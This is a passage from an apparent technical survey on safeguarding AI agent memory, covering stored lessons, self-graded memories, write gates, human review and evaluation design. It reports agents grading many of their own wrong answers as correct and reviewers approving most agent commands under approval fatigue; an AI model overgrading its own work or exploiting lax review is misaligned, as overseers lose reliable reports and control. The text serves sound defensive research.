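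One stored case is also a weak test. If borderline TSH was the real reason for diagnosis 15, the "sick" rule would still have separated case 41 from case 25, but the system would have misdiagnosed later patients. Gaines and Compton let the expert add a new feature when the recorded ones can't separate two cases. In the example of the coding agent's note, whether the tests ran in parallel is already recorded and separates the two runs, so nothing prompts the agent to look for another feature.

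### Deciding which entries to keep

Two later lines of work asked when stored knowledge is worth keeping, even if it is correct. In 1988, Steven Minton studied a planning program that learned rules about which steps to try. Each rule saved time when it applied, but the program had to check its conditions at many decisions where it did not. With enough such rules, the program could become slower than it had been before it learned anything. Minton called this the utility problem, and estimated a rule's worth as

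utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it.

A rule that saves 200 milliseconds on 2% of decisions saves an average of 4 milliseconds per decision. If checking the rule takes 5 milliseconds per decision, the program should drop it.

A large store slows an agent much less, because the agent's search returns only a few entries. But each returned entry uses tokens and may displace a better one. The formula also needs another term for agents, because a correct lesson can lower success when an agent applies it to the wrong task.

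In *Remembering to Forget* (1995), Barry Smyth and Mark Keane proposed a policy for deleting cases in case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. Deleting the least-used cases can remove the only one that solves a rare kind of problem. Their policy instead estimates which problems each case can solve. It first deletes cases whose problems another case can also solve, and leaves those with no substitute until last.

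For an agent, this policy would protect the rule for a quarterly release that Copilot's 28-day limit deletes. But it assumes that the cases are right and that future problems will resemble past ones. It would also keep a wrong lesson if no other entry covered the same topic, so a designer should apply the policy only to entries that have passed a test.

### How far the comparison holds

Agent memory stores share the conditions that made expert systems hard to maintain. Their entries affect each other, as the skills for resetting one database did. A lesson such as "validate dates in the form handler" leaves out where it applies, as an expert's justification does when a developer takes it out of context. Without a source record, a later agent knows no more about the purpose of a lesson than Digital's new maintainers knew about the purpose of an undocumented rule.

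Expert systems differ most from agent memory in how entries are written. XCON's maintainers needed months of training before they could change rules reliably, which limited how fast the rule base could grow. An agent can write sixty lessons in an afternoon, so most of the work moves from writing entries to checking them. At FGSE's 80 runs per candidate, testing as many changes as XCON had in a year (3,100) would take 248,000 agent runs. A designer who budgets only for creating lessons will repeat Digital's early mistake on a larger scale.

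Retrieval differs too, which weakens the main guarantee of ripple-down rules, that the interpreter always tests an exception when its parent rule applies. A similarity search might return the lesson without the exception, or the exception alone. Keeping a written lesson and its exceptions in the same record is therefore safer, because the agent always sees them together, although it may still ignore the exceptions. A code skill can keep the guarantee by making the exception a branch in the program.

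Testing is easier to automate for agents than it was for expert systems. Six experts needed 58 hours to check 50 orders, while a program can rerun a script's stored cases after every edit, as current regression tests for skills do. Of the expert-system practices, keeping the case that prompted each correction therefore carries over best to agents, since it now requires little more than disk space. But stored answers can go out of date, as when an XCON order includes a discontinued part, so when the environment changes, someone has to check the expected answers before using them to judge a new version.

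Occasional rewriting also looks more attractive than it did in 1980, because a model can propose a shorter set of lessons in minutes. XCON's team understood the task better when it rewrote the rules than the system's first developer had, and a model given only the lessons lacks that advantage. The model should also be given the original cases, and the new lessons should replace the old ones only if they handle those cases at least as well.

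## Tasks without a cheap check, and the use of human reviewers

Experts needed a little over an hour to check each order in XCON's 1979 test. Many tasks that agents now take on can't be checked that quickly. In research, negotiation, clinical advice and strategy, success may become clear only after months, take a lot of work to judge, or stay in dispute.

Suppose an agent negotiates packaging contracts for a company. In January, a supplier takes 8% off its price, but only after the agent offers to buy from nobody else for three years at a fixed price. The agent stores the lesson "Offer exclusivity early to get a lower price." By September it has used the lesson in 30 negotiations and won a discount in 27. In October, market prices fall by 20%, and the company still has to honor contracts that cost 15% more than new ones would.

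The lesson looked right for nine months because the agent measured the discount, while the company cared about its total cost over three years. Another hundred negotiations would only have added more evidence from discounts. The loss in October doesn't prove the lesson wrong, since the same contracts would have saved money if prices had risen.

| Task | What the agent sees at once | What would show whether the lesson is right |
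|---|---|---|
| Research | A user accepts the report | Whether other teams can reproduce the finding |
| Negotiation | The other side gives a discount | The total cost over the life of the contract |
| Clinical advice | The patient feels better within a week | Whether the patient would have recovered anyway, and whether the illness returns |
| Strategy | Sales rise in the first quarter | What sales would have been under another plan, which nobody can observe |

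Even a correct answer can produce a bad lesson. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to list the repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed. The correct answer was that there were none. The model writing the lesson could see this answer and advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved the lesson and answered "N/A" although matching repositories existed, failing all eight attempts at each. The researchers later excluded lucky successes and hid the reference answer from the model writing the lesson. The new lesson explained how to sort the repositories and check their stars, and all the attempts succeeded. The researchers made both changes together, so the case doesn't show which one mattered.

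### When the agent grades its own work

When a task has no outcome to check against, an agent often scores its own run and stores the score with the memory. Asadolahi and colleagues found that, on factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. Newer models may be stricter.

The team then tested an agent on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that the agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past attempts along with the grades it had given them. It approved 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones. If *e* is the share of queries that are wrong, the share of approved memories that are wrong is

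0.76*e* / (0.76*e* + 0.90(1 − *e*)).

When none of the approved memories is wrong, *e* is an estimated 32%, which gives a contamination rate of 28%. But wrong memories also cause new mistakes. The researchers estimated that *e* rises by 0.38 percentage points for each point of contamination among the approved memories. At 28% contamination, *e* is therefore about 43%, which raises the contamination of newly approved memories to 39%. Repeating the calculation leads to a stable level of 45%, close to the 42% the researchers observed.

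Simple automated checks reduced the damage without using any correct answers. A program looked for three warning signs: a query that crashed, timed out or gave varying results, an empty result for a question that should have had an answer, and a filter on a name that did not appear in the question. The last sign suggests that the agent copied the name from another memory. The program withdrew approval from flagged memories, 90% of which were wrong. Accuracy averaged 56.9% with these checks, 54.0% with self-assigned grades alone and 52.4% without memory. The checks added 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other.

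Such checks can help even if they miss many errors. Suppose downgrading a wrong memory brings a benefit *g* and downgrading a correct one does harm *h*. The checks help overall when the share of flagged memories that are wrong is above *h*/(*g* + *h*). If *h* is three times *g*, more than 75% of flagged memories must be wrong.

Counting later successes is a weaker safeguard when it is unclear whether a task succeeded. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a memory that credits a lesson each time the agent retrieves it before a success and debits it before a failure. Under this scheme, the exclusivity lesson would have 27 credits and three debits by September. According to Nakayashiki, evaluator errors also produced false memories in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026).

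### What to do with an unproven lesson

The table shows what an agent could do with the exclusivity lesson in January.

| Option | What the agent does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional storage | Keeps the lesson out of use until some contracts have run their course | Useful lessons wait as long as wrong ones |
| Observation only | Records the offer, the discount and "total cost unknown" | A later agent may infer the same rule |
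| Partial checks | Confirms the discount against past invoices and looks for an exit clause | A deal can pass and still lose money |
| Rubric | Scores the deal on price, length, exit terms and alternatives | The criteria may omit what turns out to matter |
| Independent source | Compares the costs of the company's earlier exclusive and ordinary contracts | There may be few comparable contracts |
| Low-stakes use | Applies the lesson only to contracts that the company can cancel within a month | Short contracts reveal little about long ones |
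| No storage | Discards the lesson | The company learns nothing from the deal |

A provisional entry needs a date when the outcome is due, a measure for judging it, and someone responsible for supplying the result. If no result arrives by that date, the entry should expire, because a missing result is not evidence that the lesson worked. The company also needs the costs of some contracts without exclusivity for comparison. The number of entries waiting equals the arrival rate times the delay, so ten lessons a week with a one-year delay leave 520 in the queue. Evidence that waiting helps is indirect. MemGuard's provisional records were part of a design that improved results, but its tests did not involve outcomes that took months.

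Storing observations has better support than storing rules. Logs of past runs worked better than stored rules in most of Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's experiments, and guidance written for one task and then discarded did better still. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent that learns only that it failed may record what went wrong but may not claim to know the correct action. Observations still need clear labels and some filtering. In *Evo-Memory* (2025), simple memory methods did notably worse when they stored both successes and failures unfiltered.

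Observations need a scope as much as rules do. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), an agent had to audit the statistics in a research paper. It retrieved a record of successfully matching the same paper's data processing to its code, and its answer lacked the required arithmetic checks.

Partial checks suit research because a report makes many small claims. Asadolahi and colleagues suggest checking that each citation exists and supports its claim, and that separate sources agree. A program can check that the units in calculations are consistent. Passing these checks doesn't show that the report's main conclusion is right, so the memory store should record which parts passed.

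A rubric turns a vague judgment into a list of criteria, but many of the criteria may be too easy to meet. In their study of retiring skills, Wang and colleagues used a model to remove rubric items that any competent attempt would satisfy, such as "the file exists". It removed 31% of the items in one collection and 51% in another. For the exclusivity lesson, a useful item would be whether the agent had compared the contract with a falling market. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* also describes cases where live feedback helped agents write better rubrics for themselves.

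Independent evidence made the largest difference in Asadolahi and colleagues' tests on factual questions. The correlation between stored scores and the truth, where 1 would be perfect, rose from 0.22 to 0.32 when GPT-5.4 regraded the answers, and to 0.81 when a verifier looked up outside evidence. A panel of models did no better than a single one. Looking up evidence suits factual questions because someone has usually published the answer. It couldn't be used in January to check a forecast of October's cardboard price, because no source would have that price yet.

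The stakes determine how sure the agent has to be of a lesson before using it. A lesson that is 70% likely to be right is worth using, on average, when the loss if it's wrong is less than 2.3 times the gain if it's right. A one-month trial contract may meet that condition even if a three-year commitment doesn't.

Discarding a lesson makes sense when the outcome will never be known and a mistake would have serious consequences. It is too strict as a general rule, because even the self-graded memories on BIRD helped slightly on average.

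### Human review as a procedure

When an important lesson can't be tested easily, the remaining option is to ask a person to review it. The procedure has to specify what the reviewer sees, which entries go to review, who may approve them and how to reverse a decision, because a rule that only requires human approval is too vague to be a safeguard.

For the exclusivity lesson, the reviewer should see:

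- the exact text that the agent will read, and where it will apply;
- the decisive lines from the negotiation and a link to the full log;
- what nobody knows yet, in this case the total cost;
- any stored entries that the lesson contradicts or replaces;
- an example of what the agent would do with and without it.

The last item matters because reviewers can miss a side effect if they see only the wording. In Yi and colleagues' experiment, students judged skill edits far more accurately when they saw tests as well as the changed text. Reviewers should see the agent's own confidence score last or not at all, since it may sway them.

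A person should review any entry that could lead to an irreversible action, applies to many users or tasks, is based on a single run or an outside party's claim, or conflicts with a trusted entry. The reviewer needs to know enough about the subject to disagree, so a clinician should approve clinical lessons and a purchasing manager should approve the lesson about exclusivity. The agent must not be able to approve its own proposals through a tool.

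*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes three agent tools that worked daily on one person's repository of job applications, language study and deadlines. The tools could add log entries freely, but the owner had to approve any change to a rule, skill or automatic check.

Human approval did not keep the rules short or free of side effects. Over 41 days, the rules grew from 4,921 to 15,122 words, even after a manual cut of about a third. One fix, a timer that synchronized files in the background, caused conflicts while agents were working. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi therefore recommends a regression test as well as human approval. The study covers only one repository, which the researcher owned.

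Undoing an approval takes more than deleting the entry. The store should keep the approved version, the approver's name and the evidence the approver saw. Anyone who notices a problem should be able to suspend the entry at once, but restoring it should require a new approval. The software then withdraws anything derived from the entry and lists the actions agents took while using it. In the example, that list would contain the 27 contracts, some of which the company might still be able to renegotiate.

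### How much one reviewer can handle

If agents propose 300 entries a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes ten hours. Reviewing only 15% of them, or 45 entries, takes 90 minutes. Safety then depends mainly on how those 45 are chosen, a step called triage.

Suppose 60 of the 300 proposals are wrong. The number that review stops is

60 × *r* × *c*,

where *r* is the share of wrong entries that triage selects and *c* is the share of those that the reviewer catches. If *c* is 80%, random selection stops about seven wrong entries. Triage that finds half of the wrong ones stops 24, and the other 36 enter the store.

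Finding half may be realistic for a model that does the triage. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had Claude Sonnet 5.5 search the repository for out-of-date statements, and it found 50% of the 47 known ones on average. At least 93% of what it flagged was correct, so a person checking its findings would waste little time. Three runs together found 64%, but nine runs with three models all missed the same 12 statements, so repeated searches would not have found all 47. The rate could be higher or lower for judging new lessons, which is a different task.

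If the other 255 entries go straight into use by default, every wrong lesson that the triage misses becomes available to agents. Keeping the entries provisional means that a miss only delays a useful lesson, and the triage can then concentrate on entries that agents are likely to need. If the entries go straight into use, the reviewer should also check a random sample of them. Checking ten a day adds 20 minutes, and after 20 working days the 200 sampled entries give a rough estimate of how many errors the triage is missing.

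Two minutes may also be too short. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well skills work, required at least one 30-minute review of every submission that passed the automatic checks. Reviewers ran agents with and without the skills, examined the failures and wrote a report with a verdict. Only 87 of 400 submissions made it into the benchmark. At that pace, a reviewer with 90 minutes a day could handle three proposals, though these reviews covered whole tasks as well as skills.

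A little expert time is still useful if it comes early. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* considers how to use just ten judgments from an expert who watches a new agent at work. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that these judgments would help most on the first memory entries about a topic.

### Reviewers who approve too readily

The value of *c* may be far below 80%. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, up from the 93% that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites from March. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue",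 in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A test with dangerous commands provides stronger evidence. According to the blog Hyrax, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the reviewer in the earlier example caught 13.6% of wrong lessons, they would stop four a day instead of 24, and at 5% they would stop one or two.

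These results are for commands, which people approve in the middle of other work, and Anthropic used them to support a switch to automatic approval. Someone whose job is to review lessons may do better. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Hyrax attributes this to more careful reading, but people may also have more reasons to disagree with a plan than with a single command.

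Still, a queue of 45 similar entries is close to the length at which the testers did worst. A designer can split the queue into short sessions, group related proposals so the reviewer judges them together, and require a written reason for each approval. An entry that nobody has reviewed in time should stay provisional. The designer can also add a few entries known to be wrong to check whether the reviewer is paying attention, but if the mistakes are obvious, the check will overstate how well the reviewer catches real ones. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 80% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones.

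### Skills that people selected

Li and colleagues compared agents with no skills, with skills that people selected, and with skills that an agent wrote for itself. In the last case, one session wrote the skills and a fresh session attempted the task with them. The current version of the benchmark has 87 tasks.

| Agent and model | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
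| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Across all 18 combinations of agent and model, curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Skills the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 8 to 12 points in the three combinations tested. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the tasks changed between versions, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

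Poor content explains only part of the loss. In ten of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the skills it had been given. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill took up effort that the task needed. Other skills contained errors. For example, one listed a 3D scan's units as millimeters, and the agent's estimate of the object's mass was off by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill warned against assuming millimeters, although the benchmark's own check later accepted that reading too.

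The gain from curated skills is also a favorable estimate, because the benchmark drew on the best quarter of public skills and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 49 public software-engineering skills in which 39 did not raise the success rate. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance dropped when agents had to pick out the curated skills from among distracting ones, and dropped further when they had to search a collection of 34,000 skills.

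The agents' poor result also does not apply to every lasting library. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents wrote their skills after seeing the task, used them immediately and had no past runs to learn from. With testing and revision, machine-written skills can do better than curated ones. In *Skill∞* (2026), GPT-6 Luna succeeded on 60.7% of SkillsBench tasks with optimized machine-written skills, 56.4% with curated skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with its own unoptimized skills.

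### Repository instructions, and what approval adds

Many software projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had added such a file. The average success rate was 59.6% without the file, 57.8% with one written by a model and 62.0% with the developers' own. Neither kind of file differed significantly from having none, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models' (*p* = 0.038). Both kinds of file made the agents test and search more, which raised costs by roughly a fifth.

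The model-written files mostly repeated what the projects already explained elsewhere. When the researchers removed all other documentation, these files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. People may therefore help most by recording what an agent can't find for itself, such as an unusual convention.

Other results are mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no improvement in correctness in three Python projects, though it could not rule out gains below 10 to 15 points. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites work by Lulla and colleagues that found instructions saved time and tokens. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the pass rate in one setting was 46% with rules that a system wrote and revised using test results, compared with 31% with rules written by people.

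None of these comparisons isolates the effect of human approval. Gloaguen and colleagues compared files from different authors, but could establish only that people had probably written or edited the developers' files. SkillsBench required people to write the task instructions but asked only that the skills be correct and general, so models may have written some of the curated skills. Its results reflect the combined effect of human selection and the work of finding good candidates and testing them.

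A test of whether a reviewer's approval helps would give three groups of agents lessons from the same agent-written pool. The first group would use all the lessons, the second only those the reviewer had approved, and the third a random sample of the same size as the approved set. The third group is needed because a smaller store can improve performance even if the reviewer's choices are no better than chance.

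## Measuring whether the safeguards work and what they cost

The random sample in the proposed test of human approval is a useful control for any safeguard that rejects entries. If a write gate rejects half of all candidates, the evaluation also needs a group of agents for which software randomly rejects half.

Zhang and Li included a random-rejection group when they tested ConsistencyGate, which checks facts against their source. On their synthetic texts, agents scored 0.47 out of 1 on questions when they stored everything, 0.44 with random rejection and 0.84 with the gate, so a smaller store didn't help by itself. For a fair comparison, random rejection and the gate have to reject facts at the same rate. In the LoCoMo conversations, random rejection kept 90% of the correct facts and the gate kept 58%, so the stores differed in size as well as accuracy.

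### Task streams with a known truth

The basic unit of the evaluation is a task stream, a series of tasks about one project in a fixed order. The order matters because an entry the agent stores at task 5 can affect every later task. For the coding agent, a stream might have 60 tasks in one repository, and every version of the agent would work through the same 60.

Before creating any tasks, the designer writes down the facts and when they change. For example, the staging server might run version 15 up to task 30 and version 16 afterwards. Anyone can then check whether a stored entry is correct at a given point.

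The stream needs both planted and natural errors. Planted errors are wrong entries that the designer submits to the store at known points, such as a misdiagnosed failure, a fix that worked by chance or a rule that is too broad. They can be counted exactly, but they may be easier to catch than natural errors, as they were in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository. Natural errors are those the agent makes in its own runs, and people identify them by checking a random sample of entries.

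Tasks meant to depend on memory may not need it. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) describes a benchmark with tasks that span sessions. In one example, a simulated customer agrees on a partial refund but asks the agent not to pay it yet. A later task requires the refund without stating the amount. In early runs, some agents paid at once, and the later task counted as a success because the refund already existed. The researchers changed the scoring so that a task succeeds only if the required change happens during that task. A program also checks that the amount appears nowhere in the later task's instructions or starting data. In the pilot study, agents without memory then solved none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions.

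The evaluation compares these versions of the agent:

| Version | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| No memory | How far the tasks depend on memory |
| Full history in the prompt | Whether the agent can act on the right information when it has it |
| Store everything | How much harm the safeguards have to prevent |
| Store everything, run a second time | How much results differ by chance |
| Random rejection at the gate's rate | What a smaller store does by itself |
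| One safeguard alone | What it achieves without the others |
| All safeguards | Their combined effect |
| All but one | What the missing safeguard adds to the rest |

In Mishra and Mishra's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on only 75% of the customer-service tasks with changed facts, even with the complete history in its prompt. The three models in the main comparison succeeded on all of them. Opus quoted the remembered refund amounts, then asked for a supervisor's confirmation because only the customer's own claims supported them. That may be sensible caution, but without the full-history control it would look like a memory failure.

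The six safeguards have 64 possible combinations, too many to run. Provenance and withdrawal catch nothing by themselves, so only the other four need to be tested alone. Those four tests, plus one with all six safeguards and six that each leave one out, make 11 versions.

### What to count

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Contamination rate | Wrong entries in use, as a share of all entries in use |
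| False accept rate | Wrong candidates that the agent stores, as a share of all wrong candidates |
| False reject rate | Right candidates that the gate turns away, as a share of all right candidates |
| Time to removal | Number of tasks from when a wrong entry enters the store, or a stored entry becomes false, until it leaves use |
| Repeat harm | Number of tasks that a wrong entry spoils after the first |
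| Lost useful lessons | Entries that a safeguard rejected or removed and that would have improved a later task |
| Tokens | Everything the models read and write, including for checks and upkeep |
| Delay | Extra time per task, and how long a lesson waits before the agent may use it |
| Human minutes | Time people spend reviewing entries and undoing their effects |

Measuring the repeated harm from bad memory entries and the loss of useful ones requires extra runs. To test whether an entry spoiled a task, the designer repeats the task several times from the same state, with and without the entry. To estimate how many useful lessons were lost, the designer restores a random sample of rejected or removed entries and measures whether later tasks go better.

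Some wrong entries will still be in use when the stream ends. They have no removal time, and leaving them out would make a store that never removes its most persistent errors look better than it is. The evaluation should therefore also report the share of wrong entries that remained at the end.

### What average success hides

Average task success can rise even while a wrong memory entry does repeated harm. Suppose memory raises an agent's success from 60% to 75% on 950 tasks, but a wrong lesson about refunds lowers it from 60% to 10% on 50 refund tasks. Overall success still rises from 60% to about 72%. The note about parallel tests might not lower success at all, because the tests still pass, though more slowly.

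Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, counted gains and losses separately. They ran three agents with and without skills on 94 questions about financial documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks. Each agent tried three skill libraries on both sets of tasks, which gave 18 comparisons. In total, the agents solved 553 tasks that they had failed without skills, and failed 324 that they had solved, so losses cancelled 59% of the gains. Every library caused at least two of these new failures, and libraries with the same net gain could cause different numbers of them.

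| Agent and tasks | Tool that wrote the library | Newly solved | Newly broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, spreadsheets | Anthropic's | 59 | 16 | 43 |
| Claude Code, spreadsheets | OpenAI's | 63 | 20 | 43 |
| Codex, financial documents | Anthropic's | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Codex, financial documents | OpenAI's | 11 | 9 | 2 |

The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks whose result changed. If a library had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely. A split of 17 to 15 is consistent with that (*p* = 0.86), while 59 to 16 is not (*p* < 0.001).

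Each agent attempted each task only once per library, so some of the changes are due to chance. A second run without skills would have shown how many. The grader also made mistakes because it could not evaluate some spreadsheet functions. Of the 663 results with formulas that it marked as failed, 226 were correct.

Some losses occurred even though the agent never opened a skill. The description of every skill stays in the prompt, which alone can change an answer. On a question about customs duties, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct rate of 37.7% when it had no skills. With each of the three libraries, it answered 38.8% without opening a skill. Tank and Nama attribute 14 of the 81 losses on financial questions to descriptions alone. A designer can test for this by giving one group of agents only the descriptions.

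In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined how skills cause such losses. They looked for tasks that an agent failed with one skill but solved with no skill or a similar one, with everything else unchanged. Of the 125 cases they confirmed, only two involved a skill that didn't suit the task. In 82, the skill was relevant but the agent got a required element wrong or left it out. For example, one agent had to report net exports as a percentage of GDP but didn't multiply by 100.

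In another 182 cases, the agent succeeded with the skill but used more tokens and more time, and at least one of the two more than doubled. The most common cause, in 67 cases, was excessive testing and checking. A safeguard written as a standing instruction, such as "run the full test suite before stopping", can have the same effect. The researchers selected these cases from a much larger set of comparisons, so the counts show how skills do harm but not how often.

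### Correct memories that agents ignore

A safeguard can improve what is stored in memory without improving what the agent does. Mishra and Mishra tested this with facts that changed partway through a series of sessions. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini retrieved the current value in 55 tasks but failed to act on it in 25 of them (45%). The search often returned the old value as well, with nothing to show which was current. The true failure rate may be somewhat lower, because the researchers used a program that looked for the value in the agent's tool calls, and a manual check of 100 cases found seven in which the program had missed a value the agent used.

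Outdated records did the most harm to a design that combined similarity search with a store that overwrites old facts. Its success fell by 25 points when the researchers corrupted records at a rate of 30%. The overwriting store alone lost 20 points when a language model extracted the facts, but this drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An earlier version that extracted facts with hand-written patterns lost at most five points, because the patterns rejected many of the corrupted records.

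Memory itself cost very little. In the simplest customer-service tasks, a session cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with the overwriting store and $0.00126 with the full history. Mishra and Mishra divide the extra cost by the extra success to find how much a solved task must be worth to justify the cost of memory. On tasks that needed memory, this was about $0.0002 for the overwriting store. Safeguards that rerun whole tasks cost far more.

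### Rankings that change with length of use

Short tests can favor the wrong design. Spencer's experiments with false claims in emails were part of a larger benchmark of simulated histories. A program wrote each fictional user's life as a list of facts with start and end dates. A model then turned the events into chats and emails, and a check confirmed that the planted facts appeared in the text. Six users had nine-week histories. The agent answered 108 questions about them after three, six and nine weeks, three times each.

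| Memory design | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with a size limit | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Similarity search | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Graph of facts with their sources | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Graph and summary combined | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Full history in the prompt | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| No memory | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |

A three-week test would have favored the summary over the graph, but a nine-week test favors the graph. The summary drops old material to stay within its limit. On questions about the earliest events, its score fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the graph's rose from 94.4% to 100%. Safeguards also need long tests because their effects can take weeks to appear. A 28-day expiry rule, for example, removes nothing in the first three weeks.

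The reversal held when a second model judged all the answers, but the result of the comparison with full history did not. At week nine, the first judge preferred the combined design and the second preferred the full history. This kind of disagreement doesn't arise where a program can check the result directly, as in Mishra and Mishra's refunds.

Spencer also used shorter histories to compare what the agent had stored with the original list of facts. The agent missed 24.2% of the questions about facts that were missing or distorted in storage, compared with 1.6% for facts stored correctly. A more careful writing process cut the errors from 8.5 to 4.0 per store but used about 4.6 times as many tokens. This supports putting more effort into checks before storage, though some facts may be harder both to store and to answer questions about. The same model also judged both the stored facts and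 the answers, so its mistakes may have exaggerated the link between storage errors and missed questions.

### Why repeated runs are not independent

Running one stream ten times does not give ten independent results, because every run has the same tasks and the same planted errors. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with an invented company's figure, five models each ran the same nine scenarios, for 45 runs in total. The choice of scenario accounted for about 69% of the variation in results. If *m* runs share each scenario and ρ is the scenario's share of the variation, *N* runs carry as much information as

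*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Here that is 45/3.75, or 12. When the researchers had only three scenarios, they had estimated ρ at 2%, so a small study may not reveal the problem. Comparing two versions of an agent on the same scenarios cancels much of the shared variation. For such comparisons, the divisor fell from about 3.6 to between 1.1 and 1.5.

Repeating individual tasks similarly adds limited information. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so a ninth run of those 93 would add little. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates variation between tasks from variation between runs of one task. If differences between tasks make up 70% of the total variance, ten runs of each of 50 tasks estimate average success about as precisely as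 one run of each of 68 tasks. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), runs that start together can also share a server fault or produce nearly identical outputs, so spreading them over several batches is better.

For a memory store, the independent unit is the whole stream, because one early entry can change everything after it. Spencer therefore treated each of the six users as one unit, even though each memory design produced 324 answers at each checkpoint. With six users, the smallest *p*-value the test could give was 0.031, and only if all six showed the same effect. On a fixed budget, adding new streams is better than repeating old ones.

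### Benefits and costs measured so far

Most of the safeguards in the table check entries one at a time, but a gate can also test a whole batch. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) describes an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software and adds to its knowledge in rounds. After two rounds, its success rate on 40 test tasks had risen from 66.0% to 80.0%. A third round lowered it to 75.5%. Success had also dropped on the 20 separate tasks used by the gate, so the gate rejected the round and removed all 52 new entries. Testing the batch takes far fewer runs than testing 52 entries separately, but rejecting it discards good entries along with bad ones.

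| Safeguard | Measured benefit | Measured cost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe tasks before storage (FGSE) | 3.6% of stored lessons harmful, against 10.6% without falsification probes | Up to 80 agent runs per candidate | Fair: parts removed one at a time, but no error ranges |
| Check against the source (ConsistencyGate) | Contamination cut from 50% to 34% and 37% in conversations | About 0.3 seconds per fact; up to 42% of right facts lost | Fair: real conversations, planted errors |
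| Review by two different models (EDV) | Contamination cut from 20% to 3.5% | Four runs per task; 18% of right lessons lost | Limited: possibly a small pool of lessons |
| Tests for new skills | 13 to 31 points more success | 25 further runs per update in one system | Fair: checks removed separately, but only in robot simulations |
| Batch test with rollback | Avoided a 4.5-point drop | 20 tasks, five runs each, per round | Limited: one rejected round |
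| Citations checked before use (Copilot) | 90% of code changes merged, against 83% without memory | A few file reads | Weak for the check: no group had memory without it |
| Withdrawal through recorded links (Tether) | 0.3% of failing items published, against 62% | A model must record every link | Good when links are complete; simulated histories |
| Deletion of outdated facts | 17.5 to 23.4 points more accuracy with perfect labels | About 18 points lost with the worst labels | Fair: three models, synthetic questions |
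| Stored verdicts and upkeep (MemGuard) | 1.1 to 6.4 points over a one-time filter | 1,000 to 2,500 more tokens per task than no memory | Good for the whole design; little on its parts |
| Lasting tests for edited skills | 8.3 to 11.4 points more on old tasks | 11% to 16% more running time; about one point lost on new tasks | Good in experiments; missed 12 of 23 real faults |
| Human review | Unknown for lessons; people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands | At least 30 minutes per submission in SkillsBench | Weak: no test isolates approval |

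These experiments measured benefits on different tasks and in different units, so the sizes of the benefits can't be compared directly. None of them ran all the safeguards on the same stream.

### When a gate pays for itself

Suppose a coding agent proposes 100 lessons, 20 of them wrong. A gate tests each lesson with eight agent runs at $0.50 each, for a total of $400. It stops 16 of the wrong lessons but also rejects 12 of the 80 right ones. Each use of a wrong lesson wastes $2, and each use of a right one saves $0.50. If the agent would use every lesson *n* times, the gate's net value in dollars is

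(16 × 2*n*) − (12 × 0.5*n*) − 400 = 26*n* − 400.

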